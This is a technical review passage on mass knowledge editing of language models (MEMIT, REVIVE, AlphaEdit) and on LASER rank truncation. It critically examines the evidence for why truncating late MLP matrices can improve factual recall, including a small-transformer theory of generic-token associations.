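| Editor | Edits | CounterFact: new answer preferred | CounterFact: neighbouring facts kept | ZsRE: new answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 7.0 | 89.7 | 35.7 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 62.3 | 48.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT with REVIVE | 10,000 | 95.6 | 62.2 | 83.5 |
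| MEMIT with REVIVE | 20,000 | 91.9 | 56.9 | 84.1 |
| AlphaEdit with REVIVE | 20,000 | 97.5 | 57.7 | 92.6 |

Both CounterFact scores compare the probabilities of two answers, so a ruined model gets about 50%. MEMIT's 62.3% is therefore much closer to failure than it looks, as its near-zero score on ZsRE confirms. REVIVE also allows some damage, since the score for neighbouring facts, which concern similar subjects and should not change, fell most of the way from 89.7% to chance. On ZsRE, where the control questions are unrelated to the edits, the corresponding score hardly changed, from 31.8% before editing to 32.0% after 10,000 edits.

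REVIVE also helped a different kind of editor, MEND, which trains a separate network to convert gradients into weight changes. After 1,000 edits to GPT-J, MEND's accuracy on edited ZsRE answers was zero without REVIVE and 81.2% with it. On CounterFact, with REVIVE, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 86.6% of cases but in only 50.8% when the prompt was reworded, which means many of the edits did not generalise.

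### Direction and size

REVIVE is stronger evidence than the correlation because it is an intervention. The researchers removed the parts of the updates that touched leading directions, and the model did not collapse. But they changed the size of the edits as well as their direction. In the GPT-J layer, the norm reached only 163 after 10,000 edits with REVIVE, versus 20,947 without it. Zhang and colleagues regard this slower growth as a benefit of protecting the leading directions, but it could also be the main reason the model survives.

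Results from AlphaEdit make this alternative plausible. AlphaEdit is designed to protect existing knowledge by projecting edits away from the directions in which ordinary activations are strongest, and it also penalises large updates. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, tested the two mechanisms separately on an instruction-tuned Llama 3 and found that the projection removes only a few dozen directions. Turning the projection off made little difference to the success of edits or to neighbouring facts over most of the range of penalties they tried, but changing the strength of the penalty made a large difference. *BetaEdit* (2026) instead attributes AlphaEdit's failure over 2,000 edits to the projection being only approximate, so that each edit slightly alters existing knowledge.

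AlphaEdit's directions come from activations and REVIVE's from the weights, so these findings do not directly refute the explanation behind REVIVE. Some evidence also suggests that direction matters. PRUNE, another editor, stops the largest singular value of the update from exceeding that of the original matrix, yet it scored zero on ZsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3. Adding REVIVE raised the score to 56.6%. But PRUNE's limit is loose, because many components of the update can each be as large as the largest original one. A cleaner control would shrink MEMIT's updates to the size they have under REVIVE without changing their directions. Another would delete the same number of randomly chosen directions instead of the leading ones.

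Liu and colleagues developed a similar method from a different theory. They treat each row of the weight matrix as a point on a sphere and measure how evenly the points are spread. Over 5,000 edits to Llama 3, sharp changes in this measure also coincided with collapse, so rotation is not the only geometric change that accompanies collapse. Their method, SPHERE, weakens the part of an update that lies along the leading input directions of W but does not restrict the output side. Averaged over Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, it improved editing performance by 16.41% over the best existing method. Keeping edits away from the leading directions therefore seems to work in practice, whichever theory of collapse is right.

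When Zhang and colleagues raised the protected share of the sum from 5% to 30%, the score for keeping neighbouring facts rose from 59.7% to 71.9% for MEMIT with REVIVE on Llama 3, but the share of reworded prompts on which the model preferred the new answer fell from 86.0% to 67.6%. Yang and colleagues saw the same trade-off when they strengthened AlphaEdit's projection, and they conclude that the removed directions also carry information that edits need.

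### Tolerance of random changes and stored facts

The edits show that components outside the protected group can store facts, even though random changes to trailing components have little effect. A random change spreads its norm over all |G| input directions in a group, while an edit of the same size can concentrate its norm on the one combination of those directions that matches its key. The edit then changes the output for that key about √|G| times as much, or about 26 times for a group of 670 directions. A model can therefore ignore random noise in these directions, as a watermark there would require, and still respond to a small change aimed at a particular input.

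The edits do not show that the smallest components can hold facts on their own, because REVIVE also leaves the whole middle of the spectrum open to edits. With τ at 10%, it protects at most about 270 of the 4,096 components, an estimate based on a random matrix of the same shape. Writing new facts into the unprotected components also does not show what pretraining had stored there. Some of the lost neighbouring facts may have been stored in the edited directions, but similar subjects also have similar keys, so an edit for one can change the answer for another even if those directions were previously unused.

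Removing a component tests its existing content more directly than adding noise to it. In Pythia's MLP matrices, removing the bottom tenth of components did more damage than removing some of the middle tenths. GLUE could miss similar damage in Llama because it measures accuracy rather than perplexity.

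## LASER: higher accuracy after cutting one matrix to low rank

The idea that a language model might work better without its trailing components comes mainly from LASER (layer-selective rank reduction), which Sharma and colleagues released in December 2023 and presented at ICLR 2024. They truncated one MLP matrix of GPT-J to 1% of its rank, without further training, and nearly doubled the share of factual questions the model answered correctly.

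Earlier researchers had pruned most of a network's parameters with little loss of accuracy, but pruning alone had rarely raised it. One exception was the filter, first posted in 2022, that Staats applied to image networks trained on partly mislabelled data. It raised test accuracy more when more labels were wrong. The small singular values did not contribute to training or test accuracy. The networks used intermediate ones to fit the mislabelled images. The filter improved accuracy by only about 0.3 percentage points in vgg19, a pretrained image network. Sharma and colleagues believe they were the first to obtain such gains in transformers.

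### Choosing the matrix, the layer and the rank

A LASER intervention has three settings: the matrix type τ, the layer ℓ (counted from 0) and the fraction ρ of the maximum rank to keep. It truncates the chosen matrix to rank ⌊ρr⌋, where r is the maximum rank, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

To choose the settings for a task, the researchers try every candidate on a validation set of 20% of the task's labelled examples, then test the most accurate one on the other 80%. In most experiments, the candidates are the up- and down-projections of every layer, each at seven values of ρ between 0.9 and 0.01. That makes 392 candidates for GPT-J, which has 28 layers. The true number was probably a little higher, because some winning settings have a ρ of 0.4, which is missing from the published list. Each candidate requires another pass through the validation set. In *Compress to Impress*,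 Sreeram, Maalouf and colleagues (2025) call this search impractical for rapid deployment and propose a shortcut.

The search does not use the test questions, so a gain on them does not come from picking whichever of several hundred candidates happened to score best on them. The search can also hardly overfit the validation examples, because choosing one of 400 candidates takes less than nine bits of information from them.

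### GPT-J on questions of fact

The researchers studied GPT-J most closely because its training data, the Pile, is public. They took their questions from CounterFact, using only its true facts, such as that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French, and not the false statements used in knowledge editing. About 20,000 facts, each in three wordings, gave 65,757 prompts. Every answer is a single token, and GPT-J counts as correct if it gives that token the highest probability.

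The original GPT-J answered 13.1% of the test prompts correctly, and the best single truncation raised this to 24.0%. That truncation kept 1% of the components of the up-projection matrix in layer 27, the last layer. This is about 40 of 4,096 components, although a caption in the paper gives the remaining rank as 4. The matrix contains about 1% of the model's weights.

The correct answers were still improbable after truncation. Their average loss fell from 5.78 to 5.05, which corresponds to a rise in typical probability from 0.3% to 0.6%.

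A matrix that was already close to rank 40 would have lost little in this truncation. To check for this, Sharma and colleagues computed the effective rank of the MLP matrices, which is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values after they are divided by their sum. If all the singular values are equal, the effective rank is the full number of components. The later layers had a lower effective rank than the earlier ones, but it was still much higher than the rank LASER could usefully reduce them to. The truncation therefore discards a substantial part of the matrix. If the components are divided into tenths, as Staats and colleagues did when removing components from Pythia's matrices, this truncation deletes the lower nine tenths and 90% of the top tenth.

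#### Early and late layers

The researchers also truncated each of the six types of matrix in every layer of GPT-J, removing between 10% and 99.75% of the components, and measured the loss on CounterFact. Severely truncating the query, key, value and attention-output matrices did little harm but also brought little improvement. Truncating the MLP matrices raised the loss in the early layers but lowered it in layers from around 20 onward, most strongly for the up-projection.

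Where truncation helped, accuracy rose steadily as the researchers removed more components, up to a point that depended on the matrix. In the example they plot, accuracy dipped when they had removed 99.95% of the components, leaving about two. Questions that the model got right at one level of truncation stayed right at deeper levels, so the gain does not come from answers changing at random between right and wrong.

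The LASER paper also tested removing a layer's matrix completely, which worked worse than the best truncation but sometimes better than keeping the full matrix. Some of LASER's benefit may therefore come from weakening a late MLP, regardless of which components remain in it.

#### Several truncations, rewordings and ordinary text

Truncating several matrices raised accuracy further, to 29.2%. The researchers chose the truncations by searching greedily through the MLP layers, starting with the last layer and the most severe truncation. The paper calls the result "top-10 accuracy", which would count an answer as correct if it were among the ten most probable tokens. But it also describes the result as a gain of 5.2 points over the 24.0% from a single truncation, so the two numbers probably use the same measure.

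LASER also made GPT-J less sensitive to wording. Among questions the model already answered correctly, the share it answered correctly in every paraphrase rose by about 24.8 percentage points.

Truncating up-projections raised perplexity on the Pile slightly, from 4.8 to 5.0, and truncating down-projections raised it to 4.9. These increases correspond to about 0.04 and 0.02 more loss per token on average. The researchers suggest that recalibrating the temperature, a constant that divides the logits before the model turns them into probabilities, might fix this, but they did not try it. If it doesn't, the discarded components helped the model predict ordinary text, even though it answered more CounterFact questions without them.

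### Eight tasks and three models

Sharma and colleagues repeated the search on eight tasks with GPT-J, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and RoBERTa, a model with 355 million parameters that fills in missing words. In two tasks, the model reads a short biography and predicts the person's gender (Bios Gender) or profession (Bios Profession). In epistemic reasoning, it decides whether one statement about what people know or believe follows from another. In WikidataQA, it completes factual statements, and in HotPotQA it answers harder questions with longer answers. The researchers turned TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, into true-or-false judgements. The last two tasks are CounterFact and FEVER, a collection of claims to classify as true or false.

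The table shows some of the largest and smallest effects. Each arrow points from the original model's result to the truncated model's, and a lower loss is better.

| Task | Model | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Matrix and layer | Rank kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bios Gender | GPT-J | 70.9 → 97.5 | 3.86 → 4.20 | up, 14 | 1% |
| Epistemic reasoning | Llama 2 | 44.8 → 63.4 | 0.78 → 0.73 | down, 28 | 1% |
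| WikidataQA | GPT-J | 51.8 → 65.9 | 3.52 → 2.86 | up, 27 | 1% |
| CounterFact | GPT-J | 13.1 → 24.0 | 5.78 → 5.05 | up, 27 | 1% |
| Bios Profession | RoBERTa | 64.5 → 72.5 | 4.91 → 6.44 | up, 3 | 90% |
| TruthfulQA | Llama 2 | 50.5 → 56.2 | 0.95 → 1.04 | up, 30 | 5% |
| CounterFact | Llama 2 | 35.6 → 37.6 | 3.61 → 3.49 | up, 28 | 5% |
| HotPotQA | GPT-J | 19.6 → 19.5 | 3.40 → 3.39 | up, 27 | 10% |

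Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of task and model. The median gain was 3.7 percentage points, and five gains exceeded 10 points. The project page, *LASER*, mentions improvements of 20 to 30 points "at times", but only GPT-J's gain on Bios Gender falls in that range.

The best layer to truncate depended on the task and the model. For Llama 2, all eight of the best truncations were in the last quarter of the layers. Five of GPT-J's were also in the last quarter, but the one for Bios Gender was in the middle of the model. Five of RoBERTa's eight were in the first third, and seven kept at least 40% of the components. The rule that late MLP matrices benefit from severe truncation therefore describes GPT-J and Llama 2 better than RoBERTa.

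In a small test outside language, the researchers truncated a transformer trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes into place. The share of puzzles it solved rose from 50.67% to 53%.

#### Accuracy up, loss up

In six of the 22 combinations where accuracy rose, the loss also rose. Bios Gender on GPT-J is the clearest case. Accuracy depends only on which of the words "male" and "female" is more probable, while the loss depends on the right word's probability among all tokens in the vocabulary. Truncation raised the loss from 3.86 to 4.20, which corresponds to a fall in the right word's probability from about 2% to about 1.5%. Accuracy still rose, to 97.5%, because the right word was more often the more probable of the two.

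Deleting components cannot add information about a person's gender, so the full model must already have had the information needed to tell the biographies apart. A simpler correction, such as adding a constant to the score of one of the two words, might have achieved much of the same gain. The LASER paper does not compare its method with such a correction.

#### Weak starting points

On some two-label tasks, the models may have been giving the same answer every time. RoBERTa and GPT-J, two very different models, both scored exactly 37.1% on epistemic reasoning before truncation. This would happen if both always chose the same label and that label was correct for 37.1% of the examples. Always choosing the other label would then score 62.9%, half a point less than Llama 2's 63.4% after its gain of 18.6 points. Similarly, on TruthfulQA, RoBERTa scored 56.2% before and after truncation, and Llama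 2 scored exactly 56.2% after it. The paper gives no score for always choosing the more common label, which would have made such cases easy to recognise, and identical scores alone don't prove that the answers were constant.

The scoring rules may also have contributed to GPT-J's large gain on CounterFact. GPT-J had to produce the answer as its next token, whereas Llama 2 could generate up to ten tokens and was correct if the answer appeared anywhere among them. A response starting with "the" was therefore wrong for GPT-J but could still be correct for Llama 2, which may be one reason Llama 2 gained only 2 points. The scoring rules cannot explain all of GPT-J's gains, because on WikidataQA GPT-J could also generate up to ten tokens and still improved by 14.1 points.

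### Facts that are rare in the training data

For each CounterFact question, Sharma and colleagues searched the Pile for every text that mentions both the subject and the correct answer. They counted these texts to estimate how often GPT-J had encountered the fact, and sorted the facts into groups with fewer than 50 mentions, 50 to 1,000, and more than 1,000. The answers that truncation corrected were most often about rare facts. They conclude that LASER makes weakly learned facts accessible.

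Their bar chart divides the number of corrected answers by the number that were already correct, which makes the gain look larger for rare facts. Suppose truncation corrects 5 answers in each of two groups, one of 100 rare facts and one of 100 common ones. If the full model already answered 5 of the rare facts and 25 of the common ones correctly, the ratio is 1 for the rare facts and 0.2 for the common ones, although both groups gained equally. The researchers also plot accuracy with and without LASER for all facts up to a given frequency. These cumulative curves avoid the problem with the ratio but make it hard to compare the gain between groups. Counting shared mentions is also an imprecise measure of how often a fact appears, because a text can name a person and a language without stating that the person speaks it.

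Even so, the corrected answers show that the model did not need the trailing components of the truncated matrix to recall these facts. GPT-J answered correctly after losing 99% of the components of its last up-projection, although rare facts might seem more likely than common ones to depend on small components, because training reinforces them less often. The facts must have come from the remaining 1% or from other matrices, such as those of earlier layers, which pass their results on through the hidden state. Sharma and colleagues make no claim about where the model stores the facts.

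### What the trailing components predict on their own

On questions that GPT-J answered correctly only after truncation, its original answer was often a very common word such as "the" or "of". To find out what the discarded components contribute, Sharma and colleagues reversed LASER on these questions, keeping the matrix's trailing components and removing the leading ones. The model then gave either another common word or a wrong answer of the right kind, as in these examples from the paper.

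| Prompt | Leading components only | Trailing components only |
|---|---|---|
| Saeed Akhtar Mirza is originally from | Mumbai | Pakistan |
| The original language of Hussar Ballad is | Russian | Portuguese |
| Mike Holmgren plays in the position of | Quarterback | Goalkeeper |
| The twin city of Wellington is | Sydney | Of |
| Yizhar Harari speaks | Hebrew | To |

As the researchers added leading components back to the trailing ones, the model's answers shifted towards common words, and the average cosine similarity between its answers and the true ones fell. The trailing components alone therefore gave answers closer in meaning to the truth, on average, than the full matrix did.

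Sharma and colleagues hypothesise that the matrix encodes conflicting responses that together produce a generic word when all components are present. For example, suppose the leading components add 3 to the score for "Dutch", 2 to "the" and nothing to "French", while the trailing components add 3 to "French", 2 to "the" and nothing to "Dutch". Each set alone favours a language, but together they give "the" a score of 4 and each language a score of 3, so the model answers "the". Removing the trailing components changes the answer to "Dutch".

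Misra's *Improving Reasoning in Language Models with LASER* calls this a denoising process that removes erroneous information. But if the trailing components favour "French" as someone's native language, they contain information about which answers are plausible, so they are not noise in the statistical sense.

The experiment supports this account only partly. It used only questions that the model answers wrong with the full matrix and right with the leading components alone, so some conflict between the leading and trailing components was certain to appear. The rest of the model was also left in place, and earlier layers may already have determined that the answer should be a language. The trailing components would then not need to contain that information. Removing the whole matrix would have tested this. If the model still named a wrong language, other parts of the model would have determined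 the kind of answer.

The example also oversimplifies the up-projection, the matrix that LASER usually truncates. Its output passes through a nonlinear function, so the effects of its leading and trailing components do not simply add up as they do in the example. The researchers say only that the trailing components "anecdotally appear" to capture wrong answers of the right type.

They left open why training would put conflicting answers into the trailing components, why the effect occurs in late MLP layers, and how it depends on the architecture. *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning* (2024) studies how the preference for generic words develops during training. On Microsoft Research's podcast *Abstracts* (2024), Ash suggests that low-quality training text might be responsible, and asks whether truncating a model has roughly the same effect as removing such text before training.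 He also wonders whether LoRA, a fine-tuning method that adds a low-rank matrix to the existing weights, works partly by cancelling information already in those weights.

### A separate truncation for every task

Each result comes from a search for the truncation that works best on one task. A gain therefore shows that at least one of several hundred truncations helps on that task, not that a typical truncation helps or that one truncation helps on most tasks. If the trailing components of a matrix were noise in general, removing them should do little harm on any task. Sharma and colleagues do not report how a model truncated for one task performs on the other seven. Their closest test measured perplexity on the Pile, where truncation made predictions slightly worse.

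The search does not always have to be exhaustive. On the project page, the researchers write that severely truncating a late MLP matrix often works. When they tried this on Phi-1.5, a small model from Microsoft, accuracy on CounterFact immediately rose by 5 to 6 points. They add that this does not always work and that there is no mathematical guarantee of improvement. The result with Phi-1.5 suggests that a similar truncation can help several models on the same questions, but it is little evidence about other kinds of task.

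*Attention Speaks Volumes* (2024) applied LASER to GPT-J to reduce bias in prompts that involve a comparison, but found "very minimal" improvements. It tested keeping between 1% and 90% of the rank of MLP matrices, attention matrices or both. The paper suggests that LASER may clean up information stored in the MLP matrices without controlling what attention passes between tokens. In the podcast, Ash likewise says that the gains occur on questions with a concrete answer rather than in general text generation.

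LASER also needs labelled examples. The first version of the abstract said it required "no additional parameters or data", which the conference version changed to "minimal additional parameters and data". For CounterFact, it uses 20% of the prompts, about 13,000 questions with known answers. Someone with that many examples could also use them to fine-tune the model, find a better prompt or correct a preference for words like "the". The paper compares LASER with the unmodified model but not with these alternatives. Ash says in the podcast that LASER improves accuracy for a fixed prompt and that prompt engineering is still useful.

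Even on CounterFact, the gain may not depend on the SVD. In an appendix, the researchers set the smallest weights in a matrix (by absolute value) to zero instead of truncating its SVD. In the late MLP layers of GPT-J, this improved accuracy about as much as LASER did. Removing a late layer's matrix entirely can also give better results than keeping all of it. Together, these findings suggest that several ways of weakening these layers help GPT-J with factual questions. To attribute the gain to the trailing components specifically, the researchers would have to remove equally large parts from elsewhere in the spectrum and show that accuracy rises less.

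Most of the experiments change one matrix at a time. GPT-J has 168 matrices of the six types that LASER considers, so the other 167 remain intact and can compensate for what the truncated one loses. The greedy search shows that several truncations can work together, but it keeps only combinations that improve validation accuracy. Truncating whole layers without such a selection can sharply reduce performance. In an informal test on Mistral-7B described in Hugging Face's *The LASER technique*, keeping only 10% of the rank of every matrix in the top four layers reduced the share of programming problems solved from 17.7% to 0.6%.

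## A small transformer that shows why truncation can help

Given the prompt "Madrid is located in", the language model Pythia-1B continues with "the north of Spain". In *How Truncating Weights Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Chen, Bruna and Bietti (2024) applied LASER to the up-projection in the model's last layer, keeping about 25 of 2,048 components. The model then continued with "Spain". The table gives the probabilities of the full model's five most likely next tokens.

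| Next token | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.499 | 0.027 |
| Spain | 0.079 | 0.300 |
| a | 0.069 | 0.002 |
| southern | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| northern | 0.021 | 0.046 |

If truncation had only suppressed the two articles and scaled up every other token equally, "Spain" would have reached about 0.18. "Southern" and "northern" rose by roughly the factor expected from equal scaling, while "Spain" rose further. But the full model also had the fact right. Its longer answer places Madrid in Spain, and it predicts "Spain" without truncation when the prompt is "Madrid is located in the country of".

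Chen and colleagues call a prediction a distributional association if the last token alone suggests it, as "in" suggests "the", and in-context reasoning if it depends on several tokens of the prompt. They later retitled the paper *Distributional Associations vs In-Context Reasoning*. To find out how training separates the two, they built a task that requires both and a transformer small enough to analyse.

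### A recall task with a generic token

The vocabulary has 65 ordinary tokens, one of which serves as the trigger, and one extra generic token. The researchers generate each training sequence as follows:

1. They draw a target at random from the ordinary tokens. The target stays the same within a sequence but changes from one sequence to the next.
2. They write the sequence token by token. After any ordinary token except the trigger, they draw the next one from the letter-pair frequencies of a small Shakespeare text.
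3. After the trigger, they write the target with probability 1 − α and the generic token with probability α.
4. They end the sequence, which is 256 tokens long, with the trigger. The model has to predict what comes next.

Suppose the trigger is "q", the generic token is "#" and the target in one sequence is "m". That sequence may contain "qm" three times and "q#" twice. In the next sequence, the target may be "t", but "#" follows "q" as often as before. A model can therefore predict "#" from the last token alone, but it has to look back through the sequence to find "m". The task comes from *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), and Chen and colleagues added the generic token.

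A two-layer transformer of width 256, trained with α = 0.5, predicted the generic token about half the time, as it should, since the token occurs that often. Without its second feed-forward layer, and with no other changes or further training, the same model predicted the correct target with a probability of about 0.98.

The model's parts explain this result. Attention in the first layer copies information about each token to the next position. At the final trigger, attention in the second layer uses this information to find positions that follow an earlier trigger, and copies the token there. The second feed-forward layer receives the final trigger as part of its input and raises the score of the generic token. The model adds the two outputs, so removing the feed-forward layer leaves the copied target with almost no competition.

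This experiment drops a whole layer rather than truncating a matrix by its singular values. The right layer to drop also depends on the architecture. Chen and colleagues tried versions where one of the two feed-forward layers was a single matrix instead of an MLP.

| First feed-forward layer | Second feed-forward layer | After dropping the first | After dropping the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | MLP | Generic token more likely | Target at about 0.98 |
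| MLP | Single matrix | Target more likely, with the larger gain | Target more likely |
| Single matrix | MLP | Generic token more likely | Target more likely |

They also tested a harder task, in which a distractor sometimes follows the trigger and the model has to count occurrences to find the target. Dropping the last MLP improved accuracy in every model from three to seven layers deep. For models trained with Adam, they truncated the last MLP's input matrix to 1% of its rank, as LASER would, instead of dropping the MLP. This significantly improved the three- and four-layer models, but the five-layer model had failed to train properly.

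### Why the feed-forward layer learns the generic token first

Within about five training steps, the small transformer was predicting the generic token almost every time. It learned to find the target only later. Chen and colleagues explain this order with an even simpler model, which has one attention layer and a single matrix as its feed-forward layer. Its embeddings already record each token's predecessor, and its trainable matrices start at zero.

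A training step changes a matrix in proportion to the average, over sequences, of

Σₖ (1[y = k] − pₖ) uₖxᵀ.

Here x is the input to the matrix, uₖ is the output direction that raises the score of token k, and pₖ is the probability the model gives that token. The term 1[y = k] is 1 if token k came next and 0 otherwise. At the start, every pₖ is 1/66.

The feed-forward matrix receives the last token, which is always the trigger, so the gradient from every sequence acts on the same input direction. With α = 0.5, the average push towards the generic token is 0.5 − 1/66, or about 0.485. Each ordinary token comes next in fewer than 1% of sequences, so the push towards it is tiny. After one step, the matrix consists almost entirely of one rank-one component that maps the trigger to the generic token.

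The value matrix of the attention layer receives much weaker signals. Attention is uniform at the start, so the matrix's input is the average of the whole sequence, and each token contributes about 1/65 of it. The push from any one token towards the generic output is therefore only α/65. To solve the task, the value matrix has to learn that a token k in the sequence makes k a likely output. It can learn this because sequences with target k contain k slightly more often than others do, which gives an additional push of (1 − α)²/65².

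The signals also vary randomly between sequences, which is the gradient noise in the researchers' argument. The paper's variance formulas, which assume that all ordinary tokens are equally common, give these values for the sizes used in the experiment.

| Matrix | Association | Average push | Standard deviation between sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | Trigger to generic token | 0.485 | 0.5 |
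| Value | Any token to generic token | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Value | Token to itself | 0.00006 | 0.003 |

Averaging over a batch of 512 sequences divides the standard deviations by about 23. That makes the feed-forward signal very clear, but the noise for copying a token is still more than twice as large as the signal. The model therefore needs many more examples to learn copying than to learn the generic association.

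The main difference between the two matrices in the table is that the feed-forward matrix's gradient signal is about 65 times stronger, so with equal learning rates it learns to predict the generic token before the value matrix has changed much. Gradient noise is a less convincing reason why the generic token ends up in the feed-forward matrix, because noise is about as large as the signal for both matrices. Chen and colleagues prove that, to predict the generic token reliably, the value matrix needs a number of sequences at most proportional to the vocabulary size, while the feed-forward matrix needs hardly more for a large vocabulary than for a small one. But these are upper bounds, so they do not show that the value matrix would fail with fewer sequences.

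### How attention comes to ignore the generic token

Once the feed-forward matrix gives the generic token its correct probability α, the average error for that token is zero. The rest of the sequence doesn't affect whether the generic token comes next, so the value matrix can't improve this prediction, and training no longer pushes the value matrix towards the generic token. The remaining errors are in predicting the targets, and over many sequences the value matrix learns to copy each ordinary token to its own output.

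The query-key matrix, which determines where attention goes, receives a useful signal only at this point, when attending to a position that holds the target, unlike attending to the generic token, raises the score of the right answer. Chen and colleagues prove that one training step from here makes attention favour positions that follow a trigger and, among these, those that hold the target. Their lower bound for the second preference is smaller by a factor of the vocabulary size, so attention should learn to find the trigger more easily than to avoid the generic token.

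Chen and colleagues observed the predicted change in an experiment with the two-layer model. They first trained it with α = 0, and it learned to attend to every position after a trigger. When they continued training on sequences with the generic token, attention moved away from that token and stayed on the targets. The mechanism also worked with five triggers instead of one.

The proof needs stronger assumptions than the experiment. It assumes unlimited data, perpendicular embeddings and an α of at most about 0.38, although the main experiment used 0.5. It also treats training as a few separate phases and analyses single steps within them. Part of the argument that attention avoids the generic token holds only if that token is rarer than the others, and the researchers note that the result reverses if it is more common. This is a serious restriction for English, where "the" is far more common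 than the names and places it competes with.

*One-Layer Transformers are Provably Optimal for In-context Reasoning and Distributional Association Learning* (Nguyen and Nguyen-Tang, 2025) extends the analysis to the end of training. For a similar task, it proves that a one-layer transformer trained on a finite number of examples approaches the best possible loss, with the feed-forward layer predicting the generic token and attention predicting the target. The proof restricts the attention matrix in advance to a form that suits the task. The paper also shows that, in the task without a generic token, unrestricted gradient descent can learn a different matrix. In its example, the cosine similarity between the learned matrix and the intended one approaches only 0.58.

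*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) reports the same order of learning in another small task, where a shallow transformer learned its output layer before its attention weights. This supports the idea that attention weights tend to be learned later, but it doesn't support any particular claim about singular values.

### Where the generic token goes without feed-forward layers

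A transformer without feed-forward layers has to store both the generic association and the copying mechanism in its attention matrices. Chen and colleagues trained such a model and truncated part of the first layer's value matrix. Keeping 5% of the rank improved its predictions a little, but keeping only 1% ruined them. The improvement at 5% was much smaller than the one from dropping a feed-forward layer in the other models.

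To find out where in the spectrum the generic association lies, they reduced the problem to one matrix W with N inputs. Input i leads to output i with probability 1 − α and to a shared generic output with probability α. With two inputs, perpendicular embeddings and a start at zero, training always produces a matrix of the form

W = β₁ (1, −1, 0)ᵀ(1, −1) + β₂ (1, 1, −2)ᵀ(1, 1).

The three rows of W contain the scores for output 1, output 2 and the generic output. The β₁ term distinguishes the two inputs. The β₂ term adds the same scores for both inputs and raises the generic score when β₂ is negative. These terms are the singular components of W, with singular values of 2β₁ and √12·|β₂|.

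As training continues, β₁ keeps growing, because a wider gap between the right and the wrong output always lowers the loss slightly. Meanwhile, β₂ adjusts to keep the generic output at probability α, so β₁ + 3β₂ approaches ln((1 − α)/α). When α = 0.3 and β₁ has reached 3, β₂ is about −0.72, and the singular values are 6 and 2.5. For input 1, the full matrix then gives the correct output 70% probability and the generic output 30%. Truncating W to rank 1 removes the β₂ term and changes these probabilities to 95% and 5%. Chen and colleagues prove that with further training, the truncated matrix's probability for the generic output falls to zero, even though the full matrix keeps predicting it.

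This is the clearest case of truncation improving answers, because every step follows from the algebra. It works only if the generic component has the smallest singular value, and that depends on the number of inputs. Let M be the difference between the scores of the correct output and a wrong ordinary one, and let L = ln((1 − α)/α). Extending the calculation to N inputs gives N − 1 components of size M, which hold the correct associations, and one generic component of size

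|(N − 1)M − NL| / √(N + 1).

For three inputs and α = 0.03, this is smaller than M once the associations are well learned. Chen and colleagues ran this case 20 times with random embeddings, and removing the third component usually improved predictions of the correct outputs. But with ten inputs, the same α and M = 10, the generic component has a size of 16.7 and is the largest, so truncation would keep the generic association and discard correct ones.

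The generic component grows with the number of inputs because the inputs all share the same association, and their contributions add up along one direction. A smaller α makes L larger and counteracts this growth, but only until M becomes large. The researchers note that with many inputs, α determines whether the generic component is the smallest, and that if it isn't, removing it requires a more careful change to the spectrum than low-rank truncation.

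In a trained single-layer language model, the direction for common words is a dominant one. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) reports that the average of the model's internal state, passed through the unembedding, gives high scores to commas, "and" and "the". This average is also the state's top principal component. This direction is in the activations, so the result doesn't show where the association lies in a weight matrix, but it is a reason not to expect generic predictions to be in the trailing components of every model.

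### The order of learning in Pythia

Chen and colleagues used Pythia's checkpoints to look for the same order of learning in real language models. Their main test was indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to a store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary", the name that occurs only once. They generated 100 such sentences with random names and tracked the probabilities of both names and "the" over the training of Pythia-1B.

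Between about 10 and 1,000 training steps, the model consistently predicted "the" and gave both names nearly equal probabilities. The correct name's probability began to rise after 500 steps, and after 2,000 it was higher than that of "the" or the other name. LASER also began to help at that stage. In a separate test with 30 prepositions and 40 unfinished sentences ending in a preposition, "the" became one of the top predictions after around 10 steps in three sizes of Pythia.

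The table shows how truncation changed the ratio between the probabilities of the correct answer and "the" at 14,000 steps.

| Task | Truncated up-projection | Rank kept | Full model | After truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Layer 11 of 16 | 0.8% | 2.3 | 12.3 |
| Madrid | Layer 16 of 16 | 1.25% | 0.16 | 11.3 |

The ratio of the answer's probability to that of "the" can rise because the answer becomes more probable or because "the" becomes less probable. On the indirect-object task, truncating the final versions of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B lowered the probability of "the", while the correct name remained highly probable. The full models already preferred the correct name, so truncation mostly strengthened that preference.

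The researchers also tested 20 factual prompts on Pythia models with 1, 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. Truncating the last layer's up-projection to between 1.25% and 4% of its rank again lowered "the" relative to the expected answers. Some prompts have many good continuations. For "The Aurora Borealis can be seen in", the expected answer is "Norway", but a correct answer could also begin with "the".

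These experiments show that Pythia learns "the" early and that some severe truncations suppress it, but not that the theory's mechanism causes either effect. Common words are easy to learn for many reasons, and the researchers searched for a suitable layer and rank for each task, as in LASER.

Work on other models also suggests that simple word statistics matter early in training. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives formulas for a transformer's weights from the dominant part of the early gradients. The formulas use statistics such as bigrams (pairs of adjacent tokens) and closely matched the weights of a transformer trained on natural text, even beyond the early stage.

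### Noise relative to a task

In the synthetic task, the generic token is noise only because of how the researchers test the model, so whether removing the second feed-forward layer helps depends on the test. During training with α = 0.5, the generic token is the right answer half the time. On sequences like these, the full model's loss at the final position is about 0.69, the lowest possible. Removing the layer leaves the generic token with at most 2% of the probability and raises the loss to at least 1.97. If the researchers test with α = 0 instead, so that only the target counts as correct, removing the layer lowers the loss from about 0.69 to 0.02.

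The removed component contains a learned statistic that in ordinary text, "the" often follows "in". A model that predicts such text should therefore give "the" a high probability after "in", but this is unhelpful for the test question. This fits the LASER result that truncation raised GPT-J's accuracy on factual questions but worsened its perplexity on the Pile.

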